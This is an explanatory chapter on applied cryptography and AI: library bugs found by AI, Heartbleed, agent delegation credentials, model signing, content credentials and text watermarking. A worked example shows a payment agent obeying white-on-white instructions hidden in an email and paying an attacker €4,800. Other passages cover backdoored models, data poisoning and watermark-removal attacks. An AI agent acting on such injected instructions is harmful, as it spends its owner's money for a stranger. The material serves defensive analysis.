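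A few methods need no hardness assumption at all. In the one-time pad, the sender and recipient share a random key as long as the message, combine it with the message bit by bit, and never use it again. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so an attacker who tried every key would get every possible message and learn only the length of the real one. This property is called information-theoretic security. Unlike AES or RSA, the one-time pad would withstand even an infinitely intelligent attacker. But someone who wants to send a 140-gigabyte model in secret must first deliver a 140-gigabyte key in secret.

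No such method can replace public-key cryptography. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every private key until one matched the public key, or every possible signature until one passed the check. If anyone can verify a signature using only public information, its security depends on these searches taking too long to finish and on nobody having found a shortcut.

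## Software, keys and AI agents that hold them

Attackers can often succeed without breaking the mathematics, because the software that does the calculations or the machine that stores the key can fail even when every hardness assumption holds. AI models have become good at finding such failures. People now also give keys to AI agents, which take actions such as booking and paying with little supervision. An agent can use its key as designed and still do something its owner never wanted.

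### How sound mathematics fails in practice

The simplest cause is a coding error. A browser recognizes a website by its certificate, a statement, signed by a certificate authority the browser trusts, that a public key belongs to that site. In March 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found that anyone could forge certificates that programs using the cryptographic library wolfSSL would accept. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes the method.

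In ECDSA, the authority's public key is a point Q on a curve. To check a signature (r, s) on a certificate with hash e, a program computes the point (e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q, where G is a fixed public point, and accepts the signature if the point's x coordinate equals r. The certificate also carries a label for the signature scheme. If an attacker set this label to "Ed25519", wolfSSL skipped the hashing, because Ed25519 does not need it at this stage. But it still ran the ECDSA check, because the authority's key was an ECDSA key. The missing hash counted as e = 0, which removed the first term. The attacker could then pick any number k, set r to the x coordinate of kQ, and set s = r/k. Since r/s = k, the program computed kQ, whose x coordinate is r, and accepted the signature.

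The contents of the certificate no longer affected the result, so the attacker could put any website's name in it. The attack needs only the authority's public key and does not require solving a discrete logarithm. The main fix was to reject any certificate whose label does not match the type of key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes another forgery that Claude found in the same library. For a less common scheme called ECCSI, the code never checked that r and s were in the permitted range, so a signature of two zeros passed.

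Side channels leak secrets through something other than the intended output, such as the power consumption of the smart cards mentioned earlier or the time an operation takes. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that tiny differences in how long a server took to reject altered messages could reveal encrypted text. Error messages alone can also leak secrets. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the public list of flaws in the most widely used cryptographic library, includes one from June 2026 that affects the decryption of messages sent under an RSA key. An attacker who can submit many altered ciphertexts and see which ones produce an error can gradually decrypt a message or forge a signature without learning the key. Daniel Bleichenbacher published the original version of this attack in 1998. OpenSSL rated the new flaw low severity because it thinks it very unlikely that any application exposes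 the errors to outsiders.

Poor randomness can reveal the key. An ECDSA signer with private key d picks a fresh secret number t for each signature and computes s = (e + r·d)/t. If the signer uses the same t twice, both signatures have the same r, and anyone can subtract one equation from the other to get t = (e₁ − e₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then d = (s₁·t − e₁)/r. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers recovered the key that signed its software. Many ciphers similarly need a nonce, a value that differs for every message encrypted under the same key. OpenSSL's June list includes a function that silently discarded the nonce an application supplied for one mode of AES and used the same starting state every time. The messages were no longer confidential, even though the cipher was sound and the application had used it correctly.

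### Heartbleed, step by step

An attacker can also steal the key. The best-known opportunity to do so was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It involved the heartbeat, a feature of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. One computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection is still open.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues describe the message format: a one-byte type, a two-byte payload length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

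1. The attacker connected to a server and sent a heartbeat with a payload of, say, four bytes, but entered 65,535 in the length field.
2. The server prepared its reply by copying the payload from memory. It used the length in the message and never compared it with the number of bytes that had arrived.
3. After the four real bytes, the copying continued through whatever lay next in the server's memory, up to about 64 kilobytes in all.
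4. The server sent everything back, and the attacker could repeat the request for more.

OpenSSL kept its private keys in the same memory, so the leaked bytes could contain the server's long-term key, current session keys, or users' passwords, as Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014) explained the day after the disclosure. The fix was again one comparison, which makes OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose length field exceeds the payload's actual length.

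Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. In traffic recorded at four sites, they found no attacks before the disclosure, but attempts began within a day and came from almost 700 sources. All but five of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix within 24 hours.

Replacing the keys went much worse. New software doesn't protect a key that somebody has already copied, so the owner has to generate another key, get a certificate for it, and have the authority revoke the old certificate. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Dumitraș (2014) found that three weeks after the disclosure, over 87% of the vulnerable certificates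 had not been revoked. Anyone who had stolen one of those keys could still impersonate the site, and browsers would have accepted the signatures as valid.

Many organizations now keep important keys in a hardware security module, a separate device that signs on request but never releases the key. A bug that leaks the web server's memory then cannot expose the long-term key, though it can still expose passwords and session keys. But the module signs whatever the server sends it, so an intruder who controls the server can get signatures for as long as the access lasts, without stealing the key.

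### What AI has found in cryptographic libraries

Experts have studied OpenSSL closely since Heartbleed, so finding new flaws in it is a fair test of a bug finder. AISLE, a security company that searches code with an AI system, reported three flaws that OpenSSL fixed in its September 2025 release, including a 15-year-old memory flaw. The January 2026 release fixed twelve more. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier quotes the company as saying that its system found all twelve, and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given a public identifier dated 2025. By April, AISLE's total had reached 20.

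| Release | Flaws credited to AI | Most severe of these |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, September 2025 | 3 | Moderate |
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | All 12 | High |
| OpenSSL, April 2026 | 5 | Low |
| wolfSSL, April 2026 | At least 1 | Critical |
| OpenSSL, June 2026 | At least 1 of 18 | High |

Most of AISLE's 20 findings were low severity. The worst of the January flaws was a memory overflow in the code that reads a certain kind of encrypted message. ITOps Times reported that it could let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine under some conditions. The overflow happened before the library had authenticated anything, so the attacker needed no key. According to heise online's *OpenSSL*, the US agency CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10, which is critical, one step above OpenSSL's own rating.

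The June figure in the table is probably far too low. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* (2026) credits the discovery of the worst of the 18 flaws to a researcher at the security firm Calif working with Claude. OpenSSL's list also credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with others, for at least seven, and SecurityWeek suspects that the company's Mythos model helped. A credit that names a person doesn't rule out discovery by AI. The wolfSSL release notes, which Solar Designer (2026) sent to a security mailing list, thank Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for the certificate forgery, while Anthropic's report credits Claude with the discovery.

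There is no clear sign that the flaws are running out. Kovacs (2026) reports in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* that each library fixed about a dozen in September, some of high severity. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three moderate and 13 low flaws fixed in the release of 1 December. Neither count shows how many of the flaws AI found. The search has to continue because developers keep adding code. Five of the December flaws are in the code for QUIC, a fairly new protocol, and one of the moderate flaws, which could let an attacker impersonate a server, is in a recent privacy feature.

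Defenders can repair flaws of this kind quickly. The wolfSSL developers released a fix 13 days after Anthropic reported the forgery. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) describes undisclosed mathematical weaknesses that instead require people to change algorithms. But others can find the same software bugs. Several teams independently reported two of AISLE's April flaws, and attackers with similar tools could have found them too.

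Anthropic used a cryptographic commitment to record when it knew about the forgery. It published a hash of its findings on 26 March, the day it told wolfSSL, and made the flaw public on 2 June. Anthropic has not released the committed text because it also mentions flaws that remain secret, so outsiders still cannot check the commitment.

### What formal verification proves

Testing shows how a program behaves only on the inputs tested. Suppose a multiplication routine gives a wrong answer for one in every 2^64 pairs of inputs. A billion random tests a second would take about 585 years on average to find a failure, but an attacker who understood the bug could choose inputs that trigger it. Formal verification replaces the tests with a computer-checked proof that covers every possible input.

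For cryptographic code, such a proof usually shows that the program computes the same function as a mathematical specification and never reads or writes outside its own memory. A proof of memory safety for the heartbeat code would have ruled out Heartbleed. Some proofs also show that the order of the program's steps and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on secret values, which closes the most common timing leaks. Firefox includes verified routines from the HACL* project, and Chrome uses elliptic-curve arithmetic that the Fiat Cryptography tool generated along with a proof.

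The specification has to include the property people care about. In the wolfSSL forgery, the ECDSA routine evaluated its equation correctly for e = 0, so a proof that the routine matched the equation would have been true but would not have prevented the forgery. The proof would have had to show that the library accepts a certificate only if the authority signed its contents. That requires covering the code that reads certificates, chooses algorithms and passes data between routines, which is long, untidy and seldom verified, and contains many of the bugs. At least 12 of the 18 OpenSSL flaws in June lay outside the core module that the US government certifies, mostly in code that handles message formats, certificates and network connections. Certification is a weaker check than proof, but the two tend to cover the same part of a library. Software that checks cryptographic proofs of computation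 can also have bugs of this kind.

Most proofs cover source code, which a compiler then translates into instructions for the processor. In 2024 a researcher found that a common compiler had turned a deliberately branch-free step in the ML-KEM reference code into instructions that branched on a secret bit, and the resulting difference in timing revealed the key. Developers can avoid this by using a compiler with its own proof or by verifying the machine instructions directly.

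The proof still assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. In 2022, researchers demonstrated an attack called Hertzbleed, which exploits the fact that some processors change their clock speed according to the data they handle. As a result, the running time of code can depend on a secret even when none of its steps do. People with physical access can also tamper with the chip. No proof about code prevents its owner from leaving the key in an unprotected file.

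### What an agent's signature establishes

If the verified code, the processor and the key storage all work, an AI agent's signature on a payment request shows the bank that somebody used the agent's key to sign exactly that request. If the agent also presents a credential from its user, the bank learns that the user authorized the key for certain actions until a certain date. The bank still doesn't learn whether the agent or a thief used the key, which model was running, what the model had read beforehand, or whether the user wanted this payment.

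There has always been a gap between authority and intention, since employees with signing powers make mistakes and fall for tricks. The gap is wider with an AI agent because its language model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email in one long input and must distinguish which parts to obey. Signatures can establish who wrote each part, and a program can label the parts accordingly, but no proof guarantees that the model will give those labels the right weight.

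If the owner pastes a card number or a private key into the agent's instructions, an attacker who can influence the model may get it to reveal the secret. A separate program can instead hold the key and sign only requests that satisfy fixed rules. This prevents the theft, but as with the hardware module, the attacker may still get the agent to misuse the key by requesting signatures that the rules allow.

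### A wrong payment in which every check passes

A design studio gives an agent access to its mailbox and a key for its bank account, with a limit of €5,000 per payment. The owner asks the agent to answer enquiries and pay outstanding invoices. A stranger then emails to ask about prices. Below the visible text, the stranger has added instructions in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to pay an overdue invoice of €4,800 to a given account and then archive the email.

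The agent reads the whole email, treats the hidden passage as part of its work, and signs a request to the bank.

| Check | What it correctly establishes |
|---|---|
| Encryption of the email | Nobody else could read it on the way |
| Signature on the email | It came from the stranger's address, unaltered |
| The agent's credential | The studio allowed this key to make payments up to €5,000 |
| Signature on the request | The agent's key approved this account and this amount |
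| One-time number in the request | Nobody is replaying an old payment |

The bank pays €4,800 to the attacker, who obtained a valid signature by asking for it in an email. This does not count as a break in the signature forgery game, and longer keys, post-quantum algorithms and verified code would not change the outcome. Computer scientists call a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy", meaning that someone who lacks the program's authority gets it to act on their behalf.

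### Credentials for delegation

A credential can still make the agent's authority narrower and easier to check. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose one built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or allow a calendar application to read their airline bookings. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. From then on, three signed records, called tokens, accompany the agent's requests:

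- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorizes this agent to act for this user. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with the permitted scope, an expiry date and a way to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

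A shop or bank that trusts the identity provider can then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do. The hashes tie the permission to one user and one agent, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. The description of the agent's limitations is useful even when nobody is attacking. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a physician's login on a telemedicine site but cannot process video. If the site had this information, it could send a specialist's recorded assessment to a human instead of letting the agent diagnose without it.

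In this design, the identity provider sees which services each agent visits and could build a detailed profile of the agent's user. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. These let the agent disclose only the facts a given service needs, but companies have less experience running them at scale.

Writing the scope of an agent's permissions is harder than signing it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one folder. An ordinary program can enforce resource limits without interpreting anything, so they make these limits the foundation and treat plain-language task instructions as guidance. A model can translate "the project files, but nothing financial" into formal rules for the user to review. But an attacker who can inject text at this stage may get the model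 to write rules that are too permissive, and the user may not notice the mistake in a long list.

Companies have since produced standards specifically for payments, and *Provable Authority* (2026) compares several of them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate an agent, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardizes how an agent goes through a checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the most relevant to the studio's problem, records the user's authorization as a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie the mandate to the contents of the transaction. If the studio's owner had to sign a mandate for each payee and amount, the €4,800 request would have had no mandate and the bank would have refused it. If the owner had instead signed a general mandate to pay invoices up to €5,000, the request would have passed. More specific mandates give more protection,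 but they also leave the owner with more of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

### How far limits and confirmation help

Spending limits do not depend on the model's judgment, so they hold even when an attacker controls the model completely. Suppose the studio allows €1,000 per payment and €2,000 per day, and somebody checks the account every five days. An attacker could take at most €10,000 between checks. Without the daily limit, the attacker could repeat the €1,000 payment until the account was empty.

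The bank has to apply such limits correctly even when requests arrive simultaneously. If €1,000 of the day's allowance remains and two copies of an agent each request €800 at the same moment, a system that checks both requests before recording either will approve both. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. The single-use credential also stops anyone from resubmitting a valid request. Other researchers have proposed a similar rule for Google's protocol.

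A list of approved payees would have stopped the stranger, provided that the agent could not add to the list itself. It would not stop a dishonest supplier already on the list from emailing the agent and persuading it to pay an inflated invoice. Payment limits also don't prevent harm that involves no payment. An agent permitted to read the mailbox and send replies can forward confidential contracts to an attacker without exceeding its scope. The studio could reduce this risk by splitting the work so that the agent that reads strangers' emails can neither pay nor send anything, although this would make the assistant less capable.

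Human confirmation lets the owner check a request against what they intended, but only if they see the true request. If the agent writes the summary, an injected instruction can shape that too, and the owner may approve a payment described as "overdue invoice, regular supplier". The bank should therefore show the account and amount itself, on a device that the agent doesn't control. Even then, a convincing fake invoice can fool the owner. Frequent requests make this worse. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without a proper review. They suggest using automatic rules for routine actions and asking the user about rare or sensitive ones, though a system that misjudges which actions are sensitive will let some dangerous ones through.

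Some wrong payments will get past all of this, and someone has to bear the loss. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. They also cite a uniform law, adopted by 49 US states, under which a party may escape the consequences of an error that the other side would have caught had it followed an agreed security procedure. That rule seems to offer the studio little help, since the bank followed every procedure. The signed records would also support the bank, because they show that the studio's own agent requested the payment.

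## Signatures on models, data and media

An AI agent's signature on a payment shows which key approved it. Developers, camera makers and AI companies also sign files so that recipients can check where a file came from. But signatures are easily separated from the content, so AI companies have begun to hide statistical marks in the content itself.

### From training to loading

A released model usually consists of several files: the weights (often split into parts), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which divides text into the short units the model processes. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) launched a specification that avoids this with one signature for the whole set.

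1. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
2. The developer signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files themselves do not change.
3. If the developer uses the Sigstore service, a public log records the signature.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log record.

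The check has to come before loading because some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

Developers can sign with a company certificate or an ordinary key pair. But Google (2025) argues that the average developer does not want to manage a key and replace it if someone steals it. Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, makes this unnecessary. The developer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties a new key to that identity. The developer's program signs the manifest and then discards the key, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot steal it.

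The signing identity can also belong to an automated training job. If the job signs the weights as soon as training ends, an employee who swaps the files afterwards cannot sign the replacement under the job's identity. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue just before publishing them. This is simpler, but the signature would also cover any change someone had made since training.

Users need to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can log in under their own name and validly sign a tampered model. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the signer's claimed identity and the provider that confirmed it as inputs.

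### The Merkle tree behind the log

Sigstore's signing certificates expire after ten minutes, so almost everyone who checks a signature does so after expiry and needs evidence that it was made while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, provides this evidence by recording when each signature arrived. The log is supposed to be append-only: its operator can add entries but never change or delete them. A data structure called a Merkle tree lets outsiders check this without downloading the whole log.

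Suppose the log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs to get four values, then two, then a single value called the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user hashes entry 3, combines it with these values in order, and checks that the result equals the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. To replace entry 3 without changing the root, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

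Outsiders can check additions in a similar way. Someone who saved the root when the log had only four entries can ask for the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If hashing the old root together with that value gives the new root, the log still begins with the same four entries in the same order.

A dishonest operator could still maintain two logs and show one to the developer and the other to a victim. Each log would pass these checks, so independent observers have to compare the roots they receive to detect the deception. The operator also does not judge whether a model is safe or its signer is honest. If someone hijacks a developer's account and signs a malicious model, the log entry will look normal. The developer can discover the theft if it searches the log for signatures under its own name.

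The log also provides the timestamp that an old signature needs if someone later breaks the signature scheme. Sigstore's signatures usually use elliptic curves, which December's undisclosed weaknesses may affect. The log's tree depends only on a hash function, so a root that independent observers saved in 2026 would still show which signatures existed then.

### Tampering, poisoning and dishonest signers

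Like a published hash, a verified signature stops anyone who controls the download server from altering or replacing the model unnoticed. An attacker who controls the server can still supply an older version that the developer signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, unless the user specifies which version they want.

Like a hash, a signature also cannot reveal poisoned training data. If a developer unknowingly trains on web pages where someone has planted false dosage advice, every hash will still match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists the prevention of dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but this is right only if the attacker alters a dataset after its owner has signed it. OpenSSF's manifest can include datasets, but like a commitment to training data, it does not prove that the training run used them.

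A dishonest developer can sign a model that it has trained to misbehave in response to a secret cue. Even if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, a signature shows users only that they have the model that the infrastructure produced. Google goes further, saying that under this condition signing guarantees that "each model user can trust the model". Signing does make a developer more accountable, because if its signature is in a public log, it will find it hard to deny having released the file.

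NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, have both integrated the specification, according to OpenSSF. A signature protects only users whose software checks it, and this checking seems less mature. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that verifies models before a cluster of servers runs them, but describes it as an early proof of concept.

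### Content credentials for pictures and sound

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has a similar standard for photographs, video and audio. A camera that supports it hashes the image, writes a manifest with details such as the device and the time, signs the manifest with a key stored in the camera, and embeds the signed manifest in the file's metadata. An image generator does the same but records that AI produced the picture. OpenAI began attaching these signed manifests, called content credentials, to generated images in 2024. Anthropic attaches them to supported files that Claude makes or processes, without identifying the user.

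Editing a photograph, even just cropping it, changes its hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches the picture. The editing program therefore writes a second manifest containing the new hash, a list of the edits and a reference to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. A newspaper's software may add a third. Readers can follow this chain back to the camera and see which key signed each step, but they usually don't have the original pixels, so they have to trust that each program recorded its edits accurately.

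Provenance metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, resizing, converting or screenshotting a file can remove or break the metadata. Verification fails if someone alters the pixels and leaves the credential in place, but a file whose credential has been removed looks like one that never had a credential. The result from OpenAI's public checking tool is therefore inconclusive when it finds nothing. The company's help page says the image may have come from an unsupported product or predate the system.

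OpenAI now adds Google DeepMind's SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels or sound, to images and supported audio to preserve some evidence of their origin. The watermark can survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information than a signed manifest. Neither method prevents a forger from releasing a fake without a label.

An intact credential can still mislead. A forger could generate a picture of a minister accepting an envelope of cash, display it on a good monitor, and photograph the monitor with a signing camera. The camera would correctly sign the image its sensor captured, the time and its model number. The signature would be genuine and the file unaltered, but the minister never took the money. Some Sony cameras also record depth, which can expose a flat screen but not a scene staged with actors.

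Cameras can also have bugs. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one camera model after a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed picture from an image the camera had not taken.

### A mark in the choice of words

Text is harder to label than a picture, because anyone who copies a paragraph leaves the file's metadata behind. AI companies can instead put a mark in the words themselves. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set out what such a mark should guarantee:

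- **Undetectability:** without the secret key, nobody can feasibly distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even by asking it any questions they like.
- **Completeness:** with the key, a detector recognizes the model's text, provided that the model had enough freedom in choosing its words.
- **Soundness:** text written independently of the key has only a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

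Undetectability also guarantees quality. If the watermark made the text noticeably worse, people could use the difference to detect it.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random number is used to pick one. Christ and colleagues replace the random number with the output of a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with another input and produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Their construction treats text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. The program computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the key and the bit's position, and writes 1 if u is at most p and 0 otherwise. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a 1 still appears with probability p.

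The detector recomputes u for every bit. It adds ln(1/u) to a score if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. For example, if p = 0.7 and u = 0.2, the program writes 1 and the detector adds 1.61. Someone writing without the key might have put a 0 there, which would have added only 0.22. Bits written independently of the key add 1 each on average, while watermarked bits add 1 + ln 2 × H(p). H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the bit is. It is 0 when the bit is certain and 1 when both values are equally likely.

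Unmarked text of 1,000 bits should therefore score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the model was equally likely to choose 0 or 1 for every bit, the marked text should score about 1,693, far above the range for unmarked text. If one value had a 99% probability at every bit, the expected score is only 1,056, which the detector cannot reliably distinguish from chance. No undetectable scheme can avoid this limit, because when a question has only one right answer, any change made to carry a mark would be visible.

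If the program used the same values of u for every reply, a user who asked one question many times would keep getting the same answer and notice. The program therefore writes the opening of each reply with ordinary randomness until the opening is almost certainly unique, then feeds it and the key into the pseudorandom function to get the values of u for the rest. The detector tries every position where the opening could have ended, and it does not need the user's prompt. The only hardness assumption is that one-way functions exist, so these watermarks would be possible even in Minicrypt.

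### Watermarks in commercial use

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A key and the few preceding words determine each choice of word. Christ and colleagues understood the output of Aaronson's proposal to be indistinguishable from ordinary text only while no two replies share a long enough passage, a condition that their own construction does not have. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect of the watermark on the content or readability of Claude's answers.

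A positive watermark test means that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, because Claude chose every word. If someone writes a witness statement in Tigrinya and Claude translates it into English, the translation will be marked even though the account is entirely their own. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key.

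OpenAI has published detection rates for its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. The rates for mathematics were much lower, as the entropy formula would predict. The detector was tuned to a false-positive rate of 1%, far above the negligible rate that Christ and colleagues require.

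Suppose a school checks 1,000 short answers, of which 50 came from ChatGPT. At these rates, the detector flags 40 of the 50 and nine or ten of the 950 that students wrote themselves, so about one accusation in five is false. A stricter threshold would protect more honest students but miss more generated answers, unless the texts were longer. OpenAI cites the risk of both errors as its reason for limiting access to the detector, for now, to approved researchers and expert organizations. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no error rates, so a teacher cannot know how much weight to give its mark.

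### Can a watermark survive a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with feasible resources can remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the content. A weak watermark withstands only specified changes, such as a limited number of altered words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

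- The attacker can judge whether a candidate answer is as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues call this ability a quality oracle.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough such changes eventually lead to a more or less random choice among all the good answers. They call this a perturbation oracle.

The result holds even if the attacker has no key, does not know which watermark the model uses, and has much less computing power than the model. The attacker does not need to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants a good grade, for example, is satisfied with any essay that would earn it. A sound watermark appears in only a small fraction of all good essays, so a nearly random good essay almost certainly lacks it. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, whose average signals started between 3.5 and 8.2 standard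 deviations above chance. After the attack, all three averages were below 1.65, a common threshold for detection, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the text only slightly worse.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related result for images. No watermarking scheme can be sound, complete and undetectable if it is also perfectly robust, meaning that the detector's answer stays the same after any change that preserves quality.

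The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), questions whether the two assumptions hold in practice. The researchers repeatedly altered watermarked texts, then asked language models which of two originals each had come from. The models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts were far from a random choice among good answers. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human reviewers. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, and in only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded the texts that had become worse.

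These experiments weaken the case that every watermark is already easy to remove, but less than the averages suggest. A quarter of the texts lost their watermark while still resembling the original, so the second assumption is sufficient for removal but not necessary. A real attacker would also use the most effective method, and the best result was close to 50% even after human review. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automated judges could make attacks viable. Zhang and colleagues predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since these tests.

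*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a quality oracle cannot exist for programs, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what a prompt asked. That is true of programs in general, but an attacker needs to judge only one program at a time, which programmers routinely do well enough with tests.

Other researchers have accepted the theorem and aimed for a weaker guarantee. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) builds watermarks from codes that look random to anyone without the key but tolerate scattered errors. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proposes a mark intended to survive a small number of edits even if the attacker knows the secret key. These watermarks are weak in Zhang and colleagues' terms, but they can still identify text that people copy without much alteration, which may cover most everyday use.

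### The duty to mark AI output

According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, OpenAI shelved a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024 after its research found that nearly a third of users would use the product less if it did so. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers serving the European market to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Models already on the market have until 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

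About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, have signed a code of practice on how to comply, but Meta declined. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way to restrict it by region. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that API customers elsewhere could switch the mark on.

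| Place | What the law requires | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Machine-readable marks on AI output; disclosure of deepfakes and of some text on matters of public interest | Yes |
| United States (federal) | No duty to watermark | No |
| California | Large providers must embed disclosures of origin and offer detection tools | No, only images, video and audio |
| China | Both visible and hidden labels, since 1 September 2025 | Yes |

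CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the European disclosure duty exempts content that people have genuinely reviewed or that is under editorial control.

The AI Act requires marks to be robust and interoperable, among other things, but only as far as is technically feasible. A study for the European Commission (2026) interprets robustness as including resilience to editing, and interoperability as being able to detect any provider's marks in the same way. The impossibility theorem suggests that resilience to editing has a limit. Interoperability is an organizational problem, because each company holds its own key. An editor who receives a suspicious article may have to ask several companies, some of which will not let the public use their detectors.

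## Keeping data secret from an AI service

Signatures and watermarks help people trace where content came from, but they don't keep it secret. Someone who asks an AI service about a medical report or a private chat may want an answer without the company being able to read the question. Ordinary encryption protects the text only on its way to the company's servers, where the company must decrypt it for the model to process it.

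### Encrypted messages and the assistants that read them

Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts each message and the recipient's device decrypts it, so the platform handles only ciphertext. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody except the sender and the recipients can learn anything about the content, even whether a message contains a certain word. The guarantee does not cover who writes to whom, when, or how long the messages are.

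When a company's cloud assistant summarizes an encrypted group chat, the company learns something that no outsider should be able to learn. The encryption still works, but a recipient's phone decrypts the messages as usual and then sends readable copies to the company. Knodel and colleagues point out that no technical measure could let people read their messages and also stop them from showing the messages to others. But unlike a person passing on a friend's letter, an app can copy every message without anyone deciding to share it.

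In their analysis, whether an assistant is compatible with end-to-end encryption depends on where the model runs, what protects the data there, and who can use a model trained on that data.

| Design | Who else could learn about the messages | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's own device | Nobody | Yes |
| Model on a server, reading plain text | The company | No |
| Model on a server, computing on encrypted text | Nobody, if the hardness assumption holds | Yes, but very slow |
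| Model inside a secure processor, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Anyone who defeats the hardware | No, though safer than plain text |
| Shared model trained on users' messages | Other users of the model | No |

The last design fails even if the company trains the model under encryption, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Differential privacy, a method of adding noise so that no single record affects the model much, only reduces this risk. To match end-to-end encryption, it would have to prevent a message from influencing the model at all, which would make training on the message pointless.

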